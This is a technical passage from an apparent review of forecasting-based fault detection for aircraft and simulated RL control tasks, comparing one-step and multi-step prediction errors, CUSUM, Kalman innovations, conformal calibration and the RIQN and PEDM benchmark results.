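Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio, the number of standard deviations by which the fault shifts the error. With a = 0.9, this ratio is 1.0 × b/σ for a one-step forecast, 3.0 × b/σ for ten steps and 3.9 × b/σ for twenty. A push half as large as a typical gust therefore shifts the one-step error by half a standard deviation, which is too little to detect in a single reading. The same push shifts the twenty-step error by almost two standard deviations.

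The improvement levels off. The ratio simplifies to

(b/σ) × √[ (1 + a)/(1 − a) × (1 − a^Δ)/(1 + a^Δ) ]

and because the last fraction is always below 1, the ratio can never exceed √19 × b/σ, or about 4.4 × b/σ. At very long horizons the forecast also stops depending on where it started. Fifty steps ahead, only 0.5% of the present deviation remains in it, so the check amounts to judging whether the current pitch is unusual in itself. It has then lost the main advantage of a forecasting monitor, which is to notice ordinary values in the wrong order.

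### Adding up one-step errors instead

Write e(t) for the one-step error at time t. In this system the Δ-step error is exactly

e(t) + a·e(t−1) + a²·e(t−2) + … + a^(Δ−1)·e(t−Δ+1)

A monitor that stores its one-step errors therefore has all the information in the longer forecast error and can weight those errors better. Every recent error contains the same push b, so there is no reason to discount the older ones. The sum of n equally weighted errors has a mean of nb and a standard deviation of σ√n, which gives a ratio of √n × b/σ. This ratio is 3.2 × b/σ for ten errors and 4.5 × b/σ for twenty, slightly better than for forecasts of the same length, and it grows without limit as n increases.

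The comparison is less one-sided soon after the fault begins. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio, in multiples of b/σ, at the first, third, tenth and twentieth faulty reading.

| Faulty reading | One-step error | Ten-step error | Twenty-step error | Sum of 10 one-step errors | Sum of 20 one-step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 3rd | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
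| 10th | 1.00 | 3.03 | 2.86 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| 20th | 1.00 | 3.03 | 3.86 | 3.16 | 4.47 |

At the third faulty reading, the long forecasts are ahead of the sums because they give recent errors more weight, while the sums still consist mostly of errors from before the fault. CUSUM largely avoids this problem because its total keeps returning to zero in normal operation, so it contains little old noise when a fault starts.

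A fault that lasts for one step, by contrast, is harder to detect in the ten-step error than in the one-step error. Suppose a single jolt of size b hits the aircraft. It shifts the one-step error by b/σ standard deviations, but the ten-step error by only 0.47 × b/σ, because the ten-step error also includes the effect of ten steps of gusts. A jolt of 5σ would be obvious in the one-step error but easy to miss in the ten-step error, where it amounts to 2.3 standard deviations. The jolt also remains in the ten-step error for ten readings, shrinking by a tenth each time. Danesh and Fern suggest that this "smearing" partly explains why longer horizons made sensor shutdowns harder to detect in their experiments.

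### The innovations approach

Control engineers have monitored one-step errors in this way for decades. *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems* (Mehra and Peschon, 1971) applied the idea to the Kalman filter, which estimates the state of a linear system from noisy measurements. The filter forecasts the next measurement and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the innovation, the gap between forecast and measurement.

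The theory in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) explains why one-step prediction errors, called innovations, are so convenient. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, the innovations are also independent, with mean zero and a spread that can be calculated in advance. A fault that acts as an extra input adds a pattern, called its signature, to the innovations without changing their noise. Detecting the fault then means finding a known pattern in independent noise. The best test multiplies each innovation by the signature's value at that step, divides by the noise variance and adds up the results.

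In the one-variable system, a constant push has the signature b, b, b and so on, so equal weights are best. A jolt has the signature b, 0, 0, so only one error matters. Whatever the fault, a ten-step forecast uses the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, counting back from the present. Those weights would be best for a fault whose effect on the one-step error grew by 11% at every step.

CUSUM can be derived from the same theory. For a push of known size b that began n steps ago, Willsky's likelihood score reduces to 2b/σ² times the sum of (e − b/2) over those n steps. The monitor doesn't know when the fault began, so it takes the highest score over all possible starting times, which gives a CUSUM total with an allowance of b/2. To detect pushes of about one degree per step, the allowance should be near half a degree, if the score keeps the sign of the error.

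Willsky also describes a trade-off in how far back to look. A long window collects more information, but a short one allows a faster response with less computation. The right length depends on the fault. With a constant push, each new step adds the same amount of information, while with a jolt in the one-variable system, only the first step adds any.

Many real faults change the rule instead of adding a push, but they often look similar in the innovations. In Willsky's example, a change in a sensor's gain resembles a constant offset, except that the size of the error varies with the quantity being measured. Similarly, a worn elevator acts like a push proportional to the command. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) uses this relation to choose test inputs. The effect on the innovations depends on past inputs as well as on the fault, so a worn elevator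 does not show up in them while the controller commands nothing.

The approach has two limits. First, a good statistical test on a filter's output does not make the whole detector optimal. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) argues that the Kalman filter does not necessarily produce the best error signal for maximizing the detection rate at a given false alarm rate, and identifies cases where engineers should not use it. Second, a learned monitor for a nonlinear system has no exact signature to look for, so the sums above are only a guide to how its errors will behave.

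Work on the relation between one-step and multi-step checks also predates learned monitors. Engineers have long used parity-space methods, which test whether a whole window of measurements is consistent with the model. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* shows a formal relationship between these methods and the Kalman filter.

### Does a horizon of Δ delay the alarm by Δ?

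Danesh and Fern's definition of the anomaly score does not support their claim that the forecast horizon, Δ steps, is a "fundamental lower-bound" on detection delay. The score at step t compares the reading at step t with a forecast from observations up to step t − Δ. The monitor makes a new forecast at every step, so if the first faulty reading arrives at step 101, the ten-step forecast from step 91 is already available for comparison.

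Suppose the monitor in the one-variable system raises an alarm when the error exceeds three standard deviations. A sudden push of 8σ shifts the ten-step error by 3.7 standard deviations at the first faulty reading, so the alarm will probably come at once. A push of 4σ shifts it by 1.9 at the first reading and 3.5 at the second. The one-step error would probably have crossed the threshold at the first reading, so the longer horizon delays the alarm by about one step rather than ten. For a weak push of 1σ, the longer horizon is faster. The mean ten-step error reaches three standard deviations at the tenth faulty reading, while the one-step error averages one standard deviation and crosses the threshold only when a gust adds to it.

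A long horizon can delay detection because the extra noise hides the early effect of a fault. The length of this delay depends on the fault and the threshold. At the start of a run, however, the monitor has no score for the first Δ steps because no forecast is old enough to check. The same fixed wait applies to each individual forecast, so one made when the fault begins cannot be checked until Δ steps later.

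Danesh and Fern also report that delays in their experiments were typically longer by about Δ at the longer horizons, though they do not give the figures. Weak faults could cause delays of about that size, because the error builds up gradually and reaches its full size only after Δ faulty readings. If so, the result would be specific to their faults and alarm settings.

### When a longer horizon helps

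The argument for adding up one-step errors assumes that the monitor keeps their signs, but RIQN's score discards them because it is an average distance between the reading and the forecast samples. Positive and negative errors then no longer cancel, and a weak push barely changes their sum. A push of 0.3σ moves the sum of twenty signed errors 1.3 standard deviations from its normal mean, but it moves the sum of twenty absolute errors only 0.26 standard deviations. The same push raises the absolute error of one twenty-step forecast by 0.80 standard deviations, because the push builds up before the calculation discards the sign. For monitors that score distances, a longer horizon can therefore detect weak, steady faults that CUSUM on one-step scores would miss.

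Another remedy is to average the signed errors before measuring their size. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) averages the last M innovations, or signed prediction errors, of a Kalman filter. With one sensor, the test statistic is M times the square of this average, divided by the variance of a single innovation. In normal operation, this statistic approximately follows a standard chi-square distribution, which the method uses to set the threshold.

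Slow sensor faults are the usual argument for long horizons. Suppose the pitch sensor suddenly reads too high by an amount B and stays that way. The first one-step error includes all of B, but the next forecast starts from the faulty reading and carries most of the offset forward, so from the second reading on, the error includes only 0.1B. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control* (1975), Bueno, Chow and colleagues found a case of this while testing failure detectors on a simplified model of NASA's F-8 aircraft. A constant offset in the angle-of-attack sensor faded from the Kalman filter's errors soon after it appeared, while the effect of an offset in the pitch-rate sensor lasted.

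The drifting altimeter behaves similarly, and a twenty-step forecast error contains twenty steps of its drift. But if a feature normally keeps its value from one step to the next, the twenty-step error equals the sum of the twenty signed one-step errors, so a running total of those errors gives the same information as the long forecast.

A learned model can change this, because it may never learn the slow effects that make drift visible. Suppose the controller removes only 1% of a deviation per step. A model that repeats the last reading has a mean squared error only 0.5% above the best possible, so training does little to correct it. If a fault then holds the aircraft away from its target, the copying model's errors look normal. Adding them up doesn't help, because they sum to the net change in the reading, which is close to zero. At a horizon of 100 steps, copying has a mean squared error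 46% above the best possible, so training directly on that horizon is more likely to teach a model that deviations normally shrink. The model would then predict that 63% of the deviation will disappear, and would register an error when none of it did.

This is an argument for forecasting accumulated features, such as net change over a period, with a model trained to predict them. It doesn't apply in the same way to long forecasts made by repeating a one-step model, such as RIQN's, because they repeat that model's mistake.

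Forecast warnings need a long horizon because the horizon is the warning time. But the forecast must also be accurate for the faulty aircraft, and in the one-variable system, the healthy model's twenty-step forecast is wrong by 8.8b on average after a constant push begins.

One classical technique could reduce this problem when engineers can list the likely faults. Willsky describes running several Kalman filters side by side, each with a model of a different condition, and updating the probability of each condition according to how well its filter predicts. A warning system could forecast with the worn-elevator model once it becomes the most probable. Willsky recommends never letting a condition's probability fall below a floor of between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, because the system would otherwise react very slowly when that condition arose.

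### Conformal calibration

A threshold of three standard deviations has a known false alarm rate only if the errors follow a bell curve of known width, and a learned model's errors may not. Conformal calibration avoids this assumption by setting the threshold from normal runs held out of training. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in autonomous systems.

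First, the monitor gives each of K held-out runs one score, such as the highest anomaly score during the run. To keep the false alarm probability at or below δ, engineers sort these scores and set the threshold at the r-th smallest, where

r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm on any run that exceeds it.

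The proof assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. Runs drawn independently under the same conditions satisfy this. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the 95th smallest held-out score only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of at most 5%. The proof holds for any score distribution and any forecasting model, however inaccurate.

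The rank r cannot be larger than K, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score among them. With only 18 runs, r is still 19, but there is no 19th score. The threshold is then defined as infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the rate with the set they actually have could be higher. With 19 runs, the monitor's true false alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9^19, or about 14%. With 99 runs, the probability of exceeding a 10% false alarm rate falls to 2.5%. The survey also gives corrections for engineers who want confidence in their particular threshold. With the simplest correction, they need more than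 900 runs to be 99% sure that the false alarm rate is below 5%.

### Covering a whole horizon

A forecast warning usually concerns every step up to the horizon, since an aircraft that drops below its safe height in half a second is in danger even if it recovers within two seconds. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) calibrate an error limit for each future step so that the true path stays within all the limits with probability at least 1 − δ. They use the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. For δ = 5% over 20 steps, each step is therefore allowed a 5%/20 = 0.25% chance of exceeding its limit. This requires at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration runs, and with exactly 399, the limit at each step is the largest error observed at that step.

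The number of runs required grows in proportion to the horizon. A 200-step horizon needs at least 3,999 runs, and Lindemann and colleagues had 5,680 for their simulated F-16. For a simulated car, they had 200 runs and left this method out. The limits also widen with the horizon, because forecasts further ahead are less accurate and because each step gets a smaller share of δ, which pushes its limit further into the tail of the errors.

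The union bound is looser than necessary when errors occur together. If a strong gust spoils all 20 forecasts at once, the bound counts that one event 20 times. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by reducing each run to one number. It divides the error at each future step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, then keeps only the largest ratio. One calibration on that number covers the whole horizon, so the minimum for a 5% limit is again only 19 runs. Without the division, the last and least accurate step would nearly always supply the maximum, and the limits for the early steps would be far too loose.

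### False alarms per step and per episode

A false alarm rate of 5% per step means an average of 50 flagged steps in a normal episode of 1,000 steps. If flags occurred independently, almost every episode would have at least one. If the monitor instead flagged every step of a few episodes and none in the rest, 95% of episodes would have no flags. A per-step rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an operator will get a false alarm during a flight.

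Bueno and colleagues noticed the same problem in their failure detectors, where their formulas gave the probability of a false alarm at each moment separately. They suggested that measures covering an interval, such as the probability that the first alarm comes at a given time, would be more useful. Those were harder to calculate because the scores at different times depended on one another.

Conformal calibration makes it fairly easy to limit the chance of a false alarm per episode. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in 1,000 steps, calibrating each step separately would require a limit of 0.005% per step and at least 19,999 episodes. Calibrating on the highest score in each episode requires at least 19 episodes. The same method works for a monitor that uses CUSUM. Engineers run the complete monitor on held-out episodes, record the highest total in each, and apply the quantile formula to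 those totals. The resulting threshold accounts for overlapping forecasts and lasting gusts because the held-out episodes contain both. It is valid only for episodes of the same length, since the total has more chances to reach the threshold in a longer flight.

### Dependence between time steps

Twenty flights of 1,000 steps give 20,000 calibration scores, one per step, but these are not exchangeable with the scores of a new flight. If weather determines most of the error and each flight has one kind of weather, the data contain closer to 20 independent values, and a threshold calibrated on all 20,000 scores may be badly wrong for the next flight.

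A correct model of the aircraft's own motion doesn't by itself make forecast errors uncorrelated over time. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a class of linear systems, that a Kalman filter's innovations (its one-step forecast errors) are uncorrelated over time only if the disturbances acting on the system are too. Gusts that last several seconds violate that condition. The paper's filter learns how the disturbances persist and adjusts its forecasts until the remaining errors are nearly uncorrelated. A recurrent network might learn how disturbances persist from normal flights.

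Long horizons reintroduce correlation between errors, because successive forecasts overlap. In the one-variable system, one-step errors are independent, but neighbouring ten-step errors have a correlation of 0.87. Formulas that ignore this dependence can give the wrong false alarm rate. In the F-8 simulations, Bueno and colleagues saw more false alarms than they had calculated and planned to study correlations between scores at different times.

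### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a monitor will detect faults. For example, a monitor could ignore all flight data and draw one random number per flight as its score. Calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, it would satisfy the guarantee but detect only 5% of faults. The 18-run monitor with the infinite threshold also satisfies the guarantee, because it never raises an alarm. Only tests with faults can show whether a score is useful.

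The guarantee also averages over conditions. If one normal flight in ten is turbulent, a monitor could raise false alarms on half the turbulent flights and none of the calm ones, and its overall rate would still be 5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing each score by its predicted size, based on the monitor's observations so far. This can even out the rates, but the formal guarantee still covers only the average rate across all normal flights.

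The same method can limit missed failures when warnings are based on forecasts. The direct method of Lindemann and colleagues calibrates how much the forecast overestimates the safety margin. Suppose the overestimate is at most 12 metres with 95% probability. If the monitor warns whenever the forecast margin is 12 metres or less, at most 5% of flights go below the safe height without a warning. This guarantee is weak when failures are rare. If only 1% of flights go too low, a monitor that never warns also meets it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to an aircraft with a worn elevator, where a warning would matter most, because the calibration flights are normal ones.

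### Calibration when conditions change

A fault breaks exchangeability, which is acceptable because the monitor should raise an alarm then. Harmless changes can also break it and push the false alarm rate above its limit, for example when engineers calibrate in summer and fly in winter, or move from a simulator to a real aircraft.

Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee to changes of limited size. One measure they use is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between calibration and operating conditions is at most ε, a false alarm can become more likely by at most ε. Engineers therefore calibrate for δ − ε in place of δ, and the rank in the quantile formula becomes

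r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

For a limit δ of 5% and an ε of 4%, the minimum rises from 19 runs to 99. Once ε reaches δ, no finite threshold can give the guarantee, however many runs there are. With a union bound over 20 steps, ε would have to stay below 0.25% instead of 5%.

Changes that seem small can be too large for this guarantee. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the standard deviation of the noise on an altitude signal increases from 3 feet to 3.5. They set ε to 0.142 to cover the resulting change in the scores. That is nearly three times the largest ε a 5% limit allows, and the example uses a δ of 20%. Engineers also have to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for a simulated robot arm from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but engineers have no such data when the monitor is meant to detect a change they did not foresee.

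The extended guarantee also reduces what the monitor can detect. It covers all conditions within ε of the calibration data, whether they differ because of winter weather or a slightly worn elevator. If the wear changes the distribution of flights by less than ε, the monitor will raise an alarm on at most a fraction δ of the affected flights, the same limit as for healthy ones.

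## The 2021 benchmark experiments with injected faults and three horizons

Danesh and Fern measured the effect of the prediction horizon by injecting faults into seven simulated tasks and checking forecasts made 1, 10 and 20 steps earlier. They mainly wanted to give other researchers a shared set of tests, and they presented RIQN, their forecasting monitor, as a baseline that could clearly be improved.

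### Seven tasks and eight faults

Three of the tasks are small control problems from the OpenAI Gym collection. The controller swings up a two-link arm in Acrobot, balances a pole on a moving cart in CartPole, and lands a craft on a pad in LunarLander. The other four tasks involve walking or running robots in the PyBullet physics simulator: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and the one-legged Hopper.

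Each task has one trained controller. The monitor is trained on 10,000 normal runs and tested on 1,000 runs for each type of fault. Each test run begins normally, then the fault starts at a random step and lasts until the run ends, so most runs supply both normal and faulty steps.

| Fault | What changes |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | Random noise, drawn afresh at each step, is added to the readings |
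| Sensor shutdown | A reading drops to zero and stays there |
| Calibration failure | A reading is multiplied by a constant |
| Sensor drift | A reading's error grows as the run goes on |
| Wind, left to right | A steady force pushes the system one way |
| Wind, right to left | The same, in the other direction |
| Gravity | Gravity differs from its training value |
| Body | The system's physical characteristics differ |

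The benchmark's code page, *Anomalous RL Environments*, describes the four sensor faults, and *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) lists all eight faults. Two of the four dynamics faults are winds in opposite directions, so the benchmark has only three kinds of changed dynamics.

Danesh and Fern avoided faults that would make the robot fall or crash soon after onset. According to the code page, such failures are easy to detect and leave no chance to test how well the controller copes. The faults they kept still lower the controllers' rewards. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, reprint the average rewards Danesh and Fern published for sensor faults. CartPole's reward fell from 500 to 431 and Ant's from 3,297 to 2,164. Across the six tasks other than Acrobot, the loss ranged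 from 14% to 35%. Acrobot, which loses a point for every step it needs, fell from −79 to −96.

The paper has two versions. The earlier one has only the sensor faults but includes three additional autopilot tasks on a simulated F-16. The later one adds the dynamics faults. Later authors have relied on different versions, so Haider and colleagues describe the benchmark as containing only observational noise, while Aljaafari and colleagues count eight fault types. Some of the figures below appear only in the earlier version, so they cover only sensor faults.

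### Which faults suited which horizon

Longer horizons made sensor drift easier to detect and sensor shutdown harder. One-step forecasts were slightly better for detecting changed dynamics. These are tendencies across the tasks, and the Walker2D results do not fit the trend that Danesh and Fern describe.

The two sensor results agree with the theory that errors from drift build up with the horizon and that a sudden jump is harder to see in a longer forecast. The result for changed dynamics is less expected, because steady wind is roughly a constant push, and in the one-variable system a ten-step forecast detected a constant push more easily than a one-step forecast did. The difference may come from the simulators. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, notes that earlier work, including this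 benchmark, used noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. Without gusts or sensor noise, a good one-step forecast can be nearly exact, so even a small change in dynamics stands out immediately. A twenty-step forecast takes its own output as input nineteen times, so much of its error in normal runs is accumulated model error. On a real robot with noisy sensors, the small advantage of one-step forecasts could disappear or reverse.

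Averaging over fault types hides most of the horizon effect. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sensor faults for an ensemble of five models, as reported in the earlier version of the paper.

| Task | Δ = 1 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| CartPole | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| LunarLander | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| Ant | 0.944 | 0.960 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.920 | 0.916 |
| Hopper | 0.916 | 0.910 |
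| Walker2D | 0.922 | 0.905 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.925 | 0.926 |

Lengthening the horizon from one step to ten helped on three tasks and hurt on four, and the overall means are almost identical. For an unknown sensor fault, choosing ten steps over one would therefore have gained nothing on average. Increasing the horizon to Δ = 20 changed little on Acrobot, where the average was 0.930, and brought Ant back down to 0.948.

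RIQN reaches every horizon by repeating the same one-step networks, so differences in training cannot explain the differences between horizons. Longer horizons may still complicate the comparison because they leave more of the normal steps at the start of a run without a score. Acrobot's normal runs last only about 80 steps, and at Δ = 20 the first quarter of each has no score. The example command in Danesh and Fern's repository starts the fault at step 20 and uses horizons of 1 and 10. Adding a horizon of 20 to that command would leave no normal step with a score, so the AUROC could not be calculated.

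Normal steps come early in each run and faulty steps come late, which also inflates the AUROC of any score that rises over time for reasons unrelated to the fault. To avoid this, Mittag and colleagues compare faulty and fault-free runs at the same time steps.

### A second look at the sensor faults

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM, their own one-step monitor, on the same seven tasks and four kinds of sensor fault. PEDM also takes the controller's action as an input. Its results show how hard each fault is for a detector that looks only one step ahead.

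| Task | Noise | Shutdown | Calibration | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Walker2D | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Forecasting one step ahead detects independent noise almost perfectly. This supports the complaint by Nasvytis and colleagues that noise drawn afresh at each step is too easy a test. Their complaint applies less well to the other three sensor faults, whose errors persist. Shutdown is hardest to detect on LunarLander and CartPole. In CartPole, this is probably because a well-balanced pole has an angle and a speed close to zero, so a sensor stuck at zero looks almost normal.

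PEDM is weakest on drift in every task except Acrobot, with an average AUROC of 0.75. This leaves plenty of room for a longer horizon to help, as Danesh and Fern found with RIQN, but Haider and colleagues did not test PEDM at longer horizons on this benchmark.

Missing the drift may also be less serious than it looks from the AUROC. In Haider and colleagues' runs, drift lowered HalfCheetah's reward by less than 1% and Walker2D's by about 1%, while noise lowered Walker2D's by about a third. They take this as a sign that the drift was a minor disturbance. That is reasonable for these short simulated runs, but a drift that continues for an hour could become serious, and the benchmark has no runs that long.

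Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published RIQN results, so they copied RIQN's averages from the original paper. The comparison between the two monitors on these tasks is therefore only approximate.

### Sensor faults against dynamics faults

RIQN detected changed dynamics less well than faulty sensors. A sensor fault directly changes the readings that RIQN forecasts, often by a large amount in one step. Wind or altered gravity affects them only through the system's motion, and the controller counteracts that effect.

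On Acrobot, RIQN scored 0.951 in the version of the paper with only sensor faults and 0.890 in the version that includes dynamics faults. Danesh and Fern may have changed other settings between versions, so the new faults may not account for the whole drop.

Haider and colleagues found a much larger weakness on four tasks of their own, where they changed the robot's mass, pushed on part of its body or altered the controller's actions. For severe disturbances, RIQN's average AUROC was 0.67 on HalfCheetah, 0.55 on CartPole, and below 0.5 on two robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher. This is a harsh test of RIQN. Haider and colleagues collected only 50 normal runs for each task and trained on 45, while Danesh and Fern had 10,000. RIQN also does not take the controller's actions as input, and three of the five kinds of disturbance alter those actions. Even so, an engineer with only a few dozen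 normal runs should expect something closer to these figures than to those Danesh and Fern published.

### Comparing predictors

Danesh and Fern compared RIQN with three simpler baselines. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, RIQN beat several baseline detectors in several of the environments. It was the strongest starting point in the paper, but not the best choice in every environment.

Recurrent memory raised the AUROC on Acrobot from 0.783 to 0.890. The earlier version of the paper gives the same comparison at all three horizons.

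| Task and predictor | Δ = 1 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, with memory | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Acrobot, without memory | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| Ant, with memory | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| Ant, without memory | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.800 |

Danesh and Fern write that the benefit of memory is especially noticeable at longer horizons. The figures only partly support this. On Ant, the benefit grows from 0.114 at one step to about 0.15 at ten and twenty. On Acrobot, it is 0.141 at one step, 0.152 at ten and 0.140 at twenty. Most of the benefit is already present at one step, before the monitor has fed any forecast back into itself, so errors accumulating over repeated forecasts cannot be the main reason memory helps.

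It is also unclear what memory adds on Acrobot. The current readings already contain both joint angles and both speeds, which should determine the next reading if the controller always takes the same action in the same state. The recurrent network may have learned the task better. It may also react more strongly to faulty input because its memory still holds readings from before the fault.

Using five models instead of one helped far less. In the earlier version, the ensemble did better in 12 of 14 comparisons, across seven tasks and two horizons. It tied on Acrobot at Δ = 10 and did worse on LunarLander at Δ = 1, where the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.910. The average gain in AUROC was about 0.006, and the largest was 0.017, on Acrobot at Δ = 1. The table has no margins of error, so it is unclear how many of these gains would remain after retraining the networks from new starting weights.

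The gain from using an ensemble is small in these experiments. Ensembles might help monitoring more with far fewer than 10,000 normal runs per task, but the experiments do not test that.

### Delays and false alarms

The earlier version of the paper gives the figures behind the reported increase in delay of about Δ. For each horizon, it lists the average delay for alarms based on RIQN's anomaly scores and for alarms based on the original features.

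| Task and signal | Δ = 1 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, anomaly scores | 2.5 | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| Acrobot, original features | 6.4 | 17.1 | 28.1 |
| HalfCheetah, anomaly scores | 2.3 | 11.1 | 23.3 |
| HalfCheetah, original features | 7.3 | 18.5 | 29.3 |
| Hopper, anomaly scores | 2.0 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Hopper, original features | 5.8 | 18.0 | 28.1 |

At every horizon, alarms based on the anomaly scores came four to eight steps sooner than alarms based on the features. This is good evidence that forecasting helps, at least compared with an alarm rule that has no model of the system's dynamics.

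The increase in delay with the horizon looks suspicious, however. An original feature is a reading, so its value does not depend on how far ahead the monitor forecasts. An alarm based on it should take the same time at any horizon, yet on Hopper the delay rises from 5.8 steps to 28.1. Most likely, the measuring procedure adds the horizon to every delay, for example by counting from the moment of the forecast. Subtracting Δ − 1 from the delays for the anomaly scores leaves 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 steps on Hopper, and 2.5, 2.4 and 3.0 steps on Acrobot. If this explanation is right, RIQN reacted to faults about equally fast at all three horizons on these two tasks, and the long delays come from how they were measured. This would also fit the earlier argument that a ten-step check can react to the first faulty reading.

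The delays also have to be judged against the false alarm rates, which Danesh and Fern report as around 10%. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps, ignoring the system, would have an average delay of nine steps. A delay of two steps is clearly better than that, but a true delay of 11 steps would not be, unless the false alarms came in clusters and a random alarm therefore took longer to arrive.

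A false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for most practical uses. At ten readings a second, the detector would flag a healthy system once a second on average. The published delays do not show how much longer detection would take with a stricter threshold.

### From the benchmark to a working monitor

The design is well suited to comparing horizons for each fault because the fault type and starting time are known, each type has 1,000 runs, and only the horizon changes between comparisons. In a working monitor, the horizon has to be set before anyone knows the fault, so taking the best horizon for each fault from the published results would overstate how well such a monitor performs.

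One way around this is to check several horizons at once. RIQN already forecasts steps 1 and 10 before it reaches step 20, so the extra forecasts need almost no additional computation. The monitor could raise an alarm if any check failed. Each of the three checks could cause a false alarm, so the engineer would have to calibrate the threshold on the combined result.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how useful a monitor would be when faults are rare, because every test run contains a fault. AUROC does not account for how common faults are, which affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 steps are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty steps and 10% of the normal ones. It will raise 90 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

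The experiments also have no intermittent faults, since an injected fault never goes away. A loose connector that cuts out for half a second would test the monitor differently and would probably favour short horizons. Danesh and Fern also left out faults that quickly cause a crash, where a few steps of delay would matter most.

All the normal test data come from the same simulators as the training data. On a real robot, batteries run down, joints warm up and floors vary, so even normal runs gradually stop matching the training data. Such changes could raise the false alarm rate, perhaps more at long horizons, where small mismatches build up. The experiments also use only one trained controller per task, so it is unclear whether a horizon suits the task or just the way that controller moves.

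The monitor's public code was last updated in October 2021, and the benchmark's code page still describes only the sensor faults and lists new fault types as future work. Many researchers have since moved to other tests. Aljaafari and colleagues use CartPole, Reacher and Pusher, with faults from two later benchmarks, and do not include RIQN in their comparison. The eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested in OOD-RL-Bench do not include it either. Neither study repeats the comparison of the three horizons.

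## Later detectors and the results their authors reported

RIQN forecasts up to 20 steps ahead without using the controller's actions. PEDM, which Haider and colleagues published in 2023, takes the action as an input and forecasts only the next step. They argued that learned models predict well over short horizons but much worse over long ones, and that a monitor can avoid this problem by checking one transition at a time.

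### The smallest of a thousand errors

PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) consists of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the normal data. Given the current state and action, each network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for every feature of the next state. At every step, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. Each sample's error is its squared difference from the actual next state, averaged over the features. The anomaly score is the smallest of the 1,000 errors.

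With this score, a transition counts as normal if at least one sample is accurate, which suits a system with several possible next states. In the two-peaked example with samples at 2 and 8 degrees, where mean distance fails, the smallest squared error is zero for a reading of 2 and 9 for a reading of 5. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and largest error, but the smallest worked best in every scenario they tested.

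PEDM can miss anomalies when its forecast is wide, because some sample will be close to almost any reading. Each of its networks can produce only one bell curve. If a network were trained on an aircraft that either levels off at a pitch of 2 degrees or climbs at 8, it would centre the curve on 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The samples would then cover the whole range, so a pitch of 5 degrees would get an anomaly score of almost zero even though it never occurs in normal flight.

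Turbulence has a similar effect. After a four-degree command, the worn elevator produces a pitch rate of one degree a second where the model expects two. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 in smooth air, the nearest of 1,000 samples is typically about 0.7 from the faulty reading, and the squared error of roughly 0.5 stands out. If turbulence widens the standard deviation to 0.6, about 33 samples land within 0.1 of the faulty reading, and the score is practically zero. A single low reading is weak evidence of a fault in turbulence anyway, but a long series of readings that are all too low would be strong evidence. Taking the minimum error discards that evidence, because the near-zero scores add up to a total near zero.

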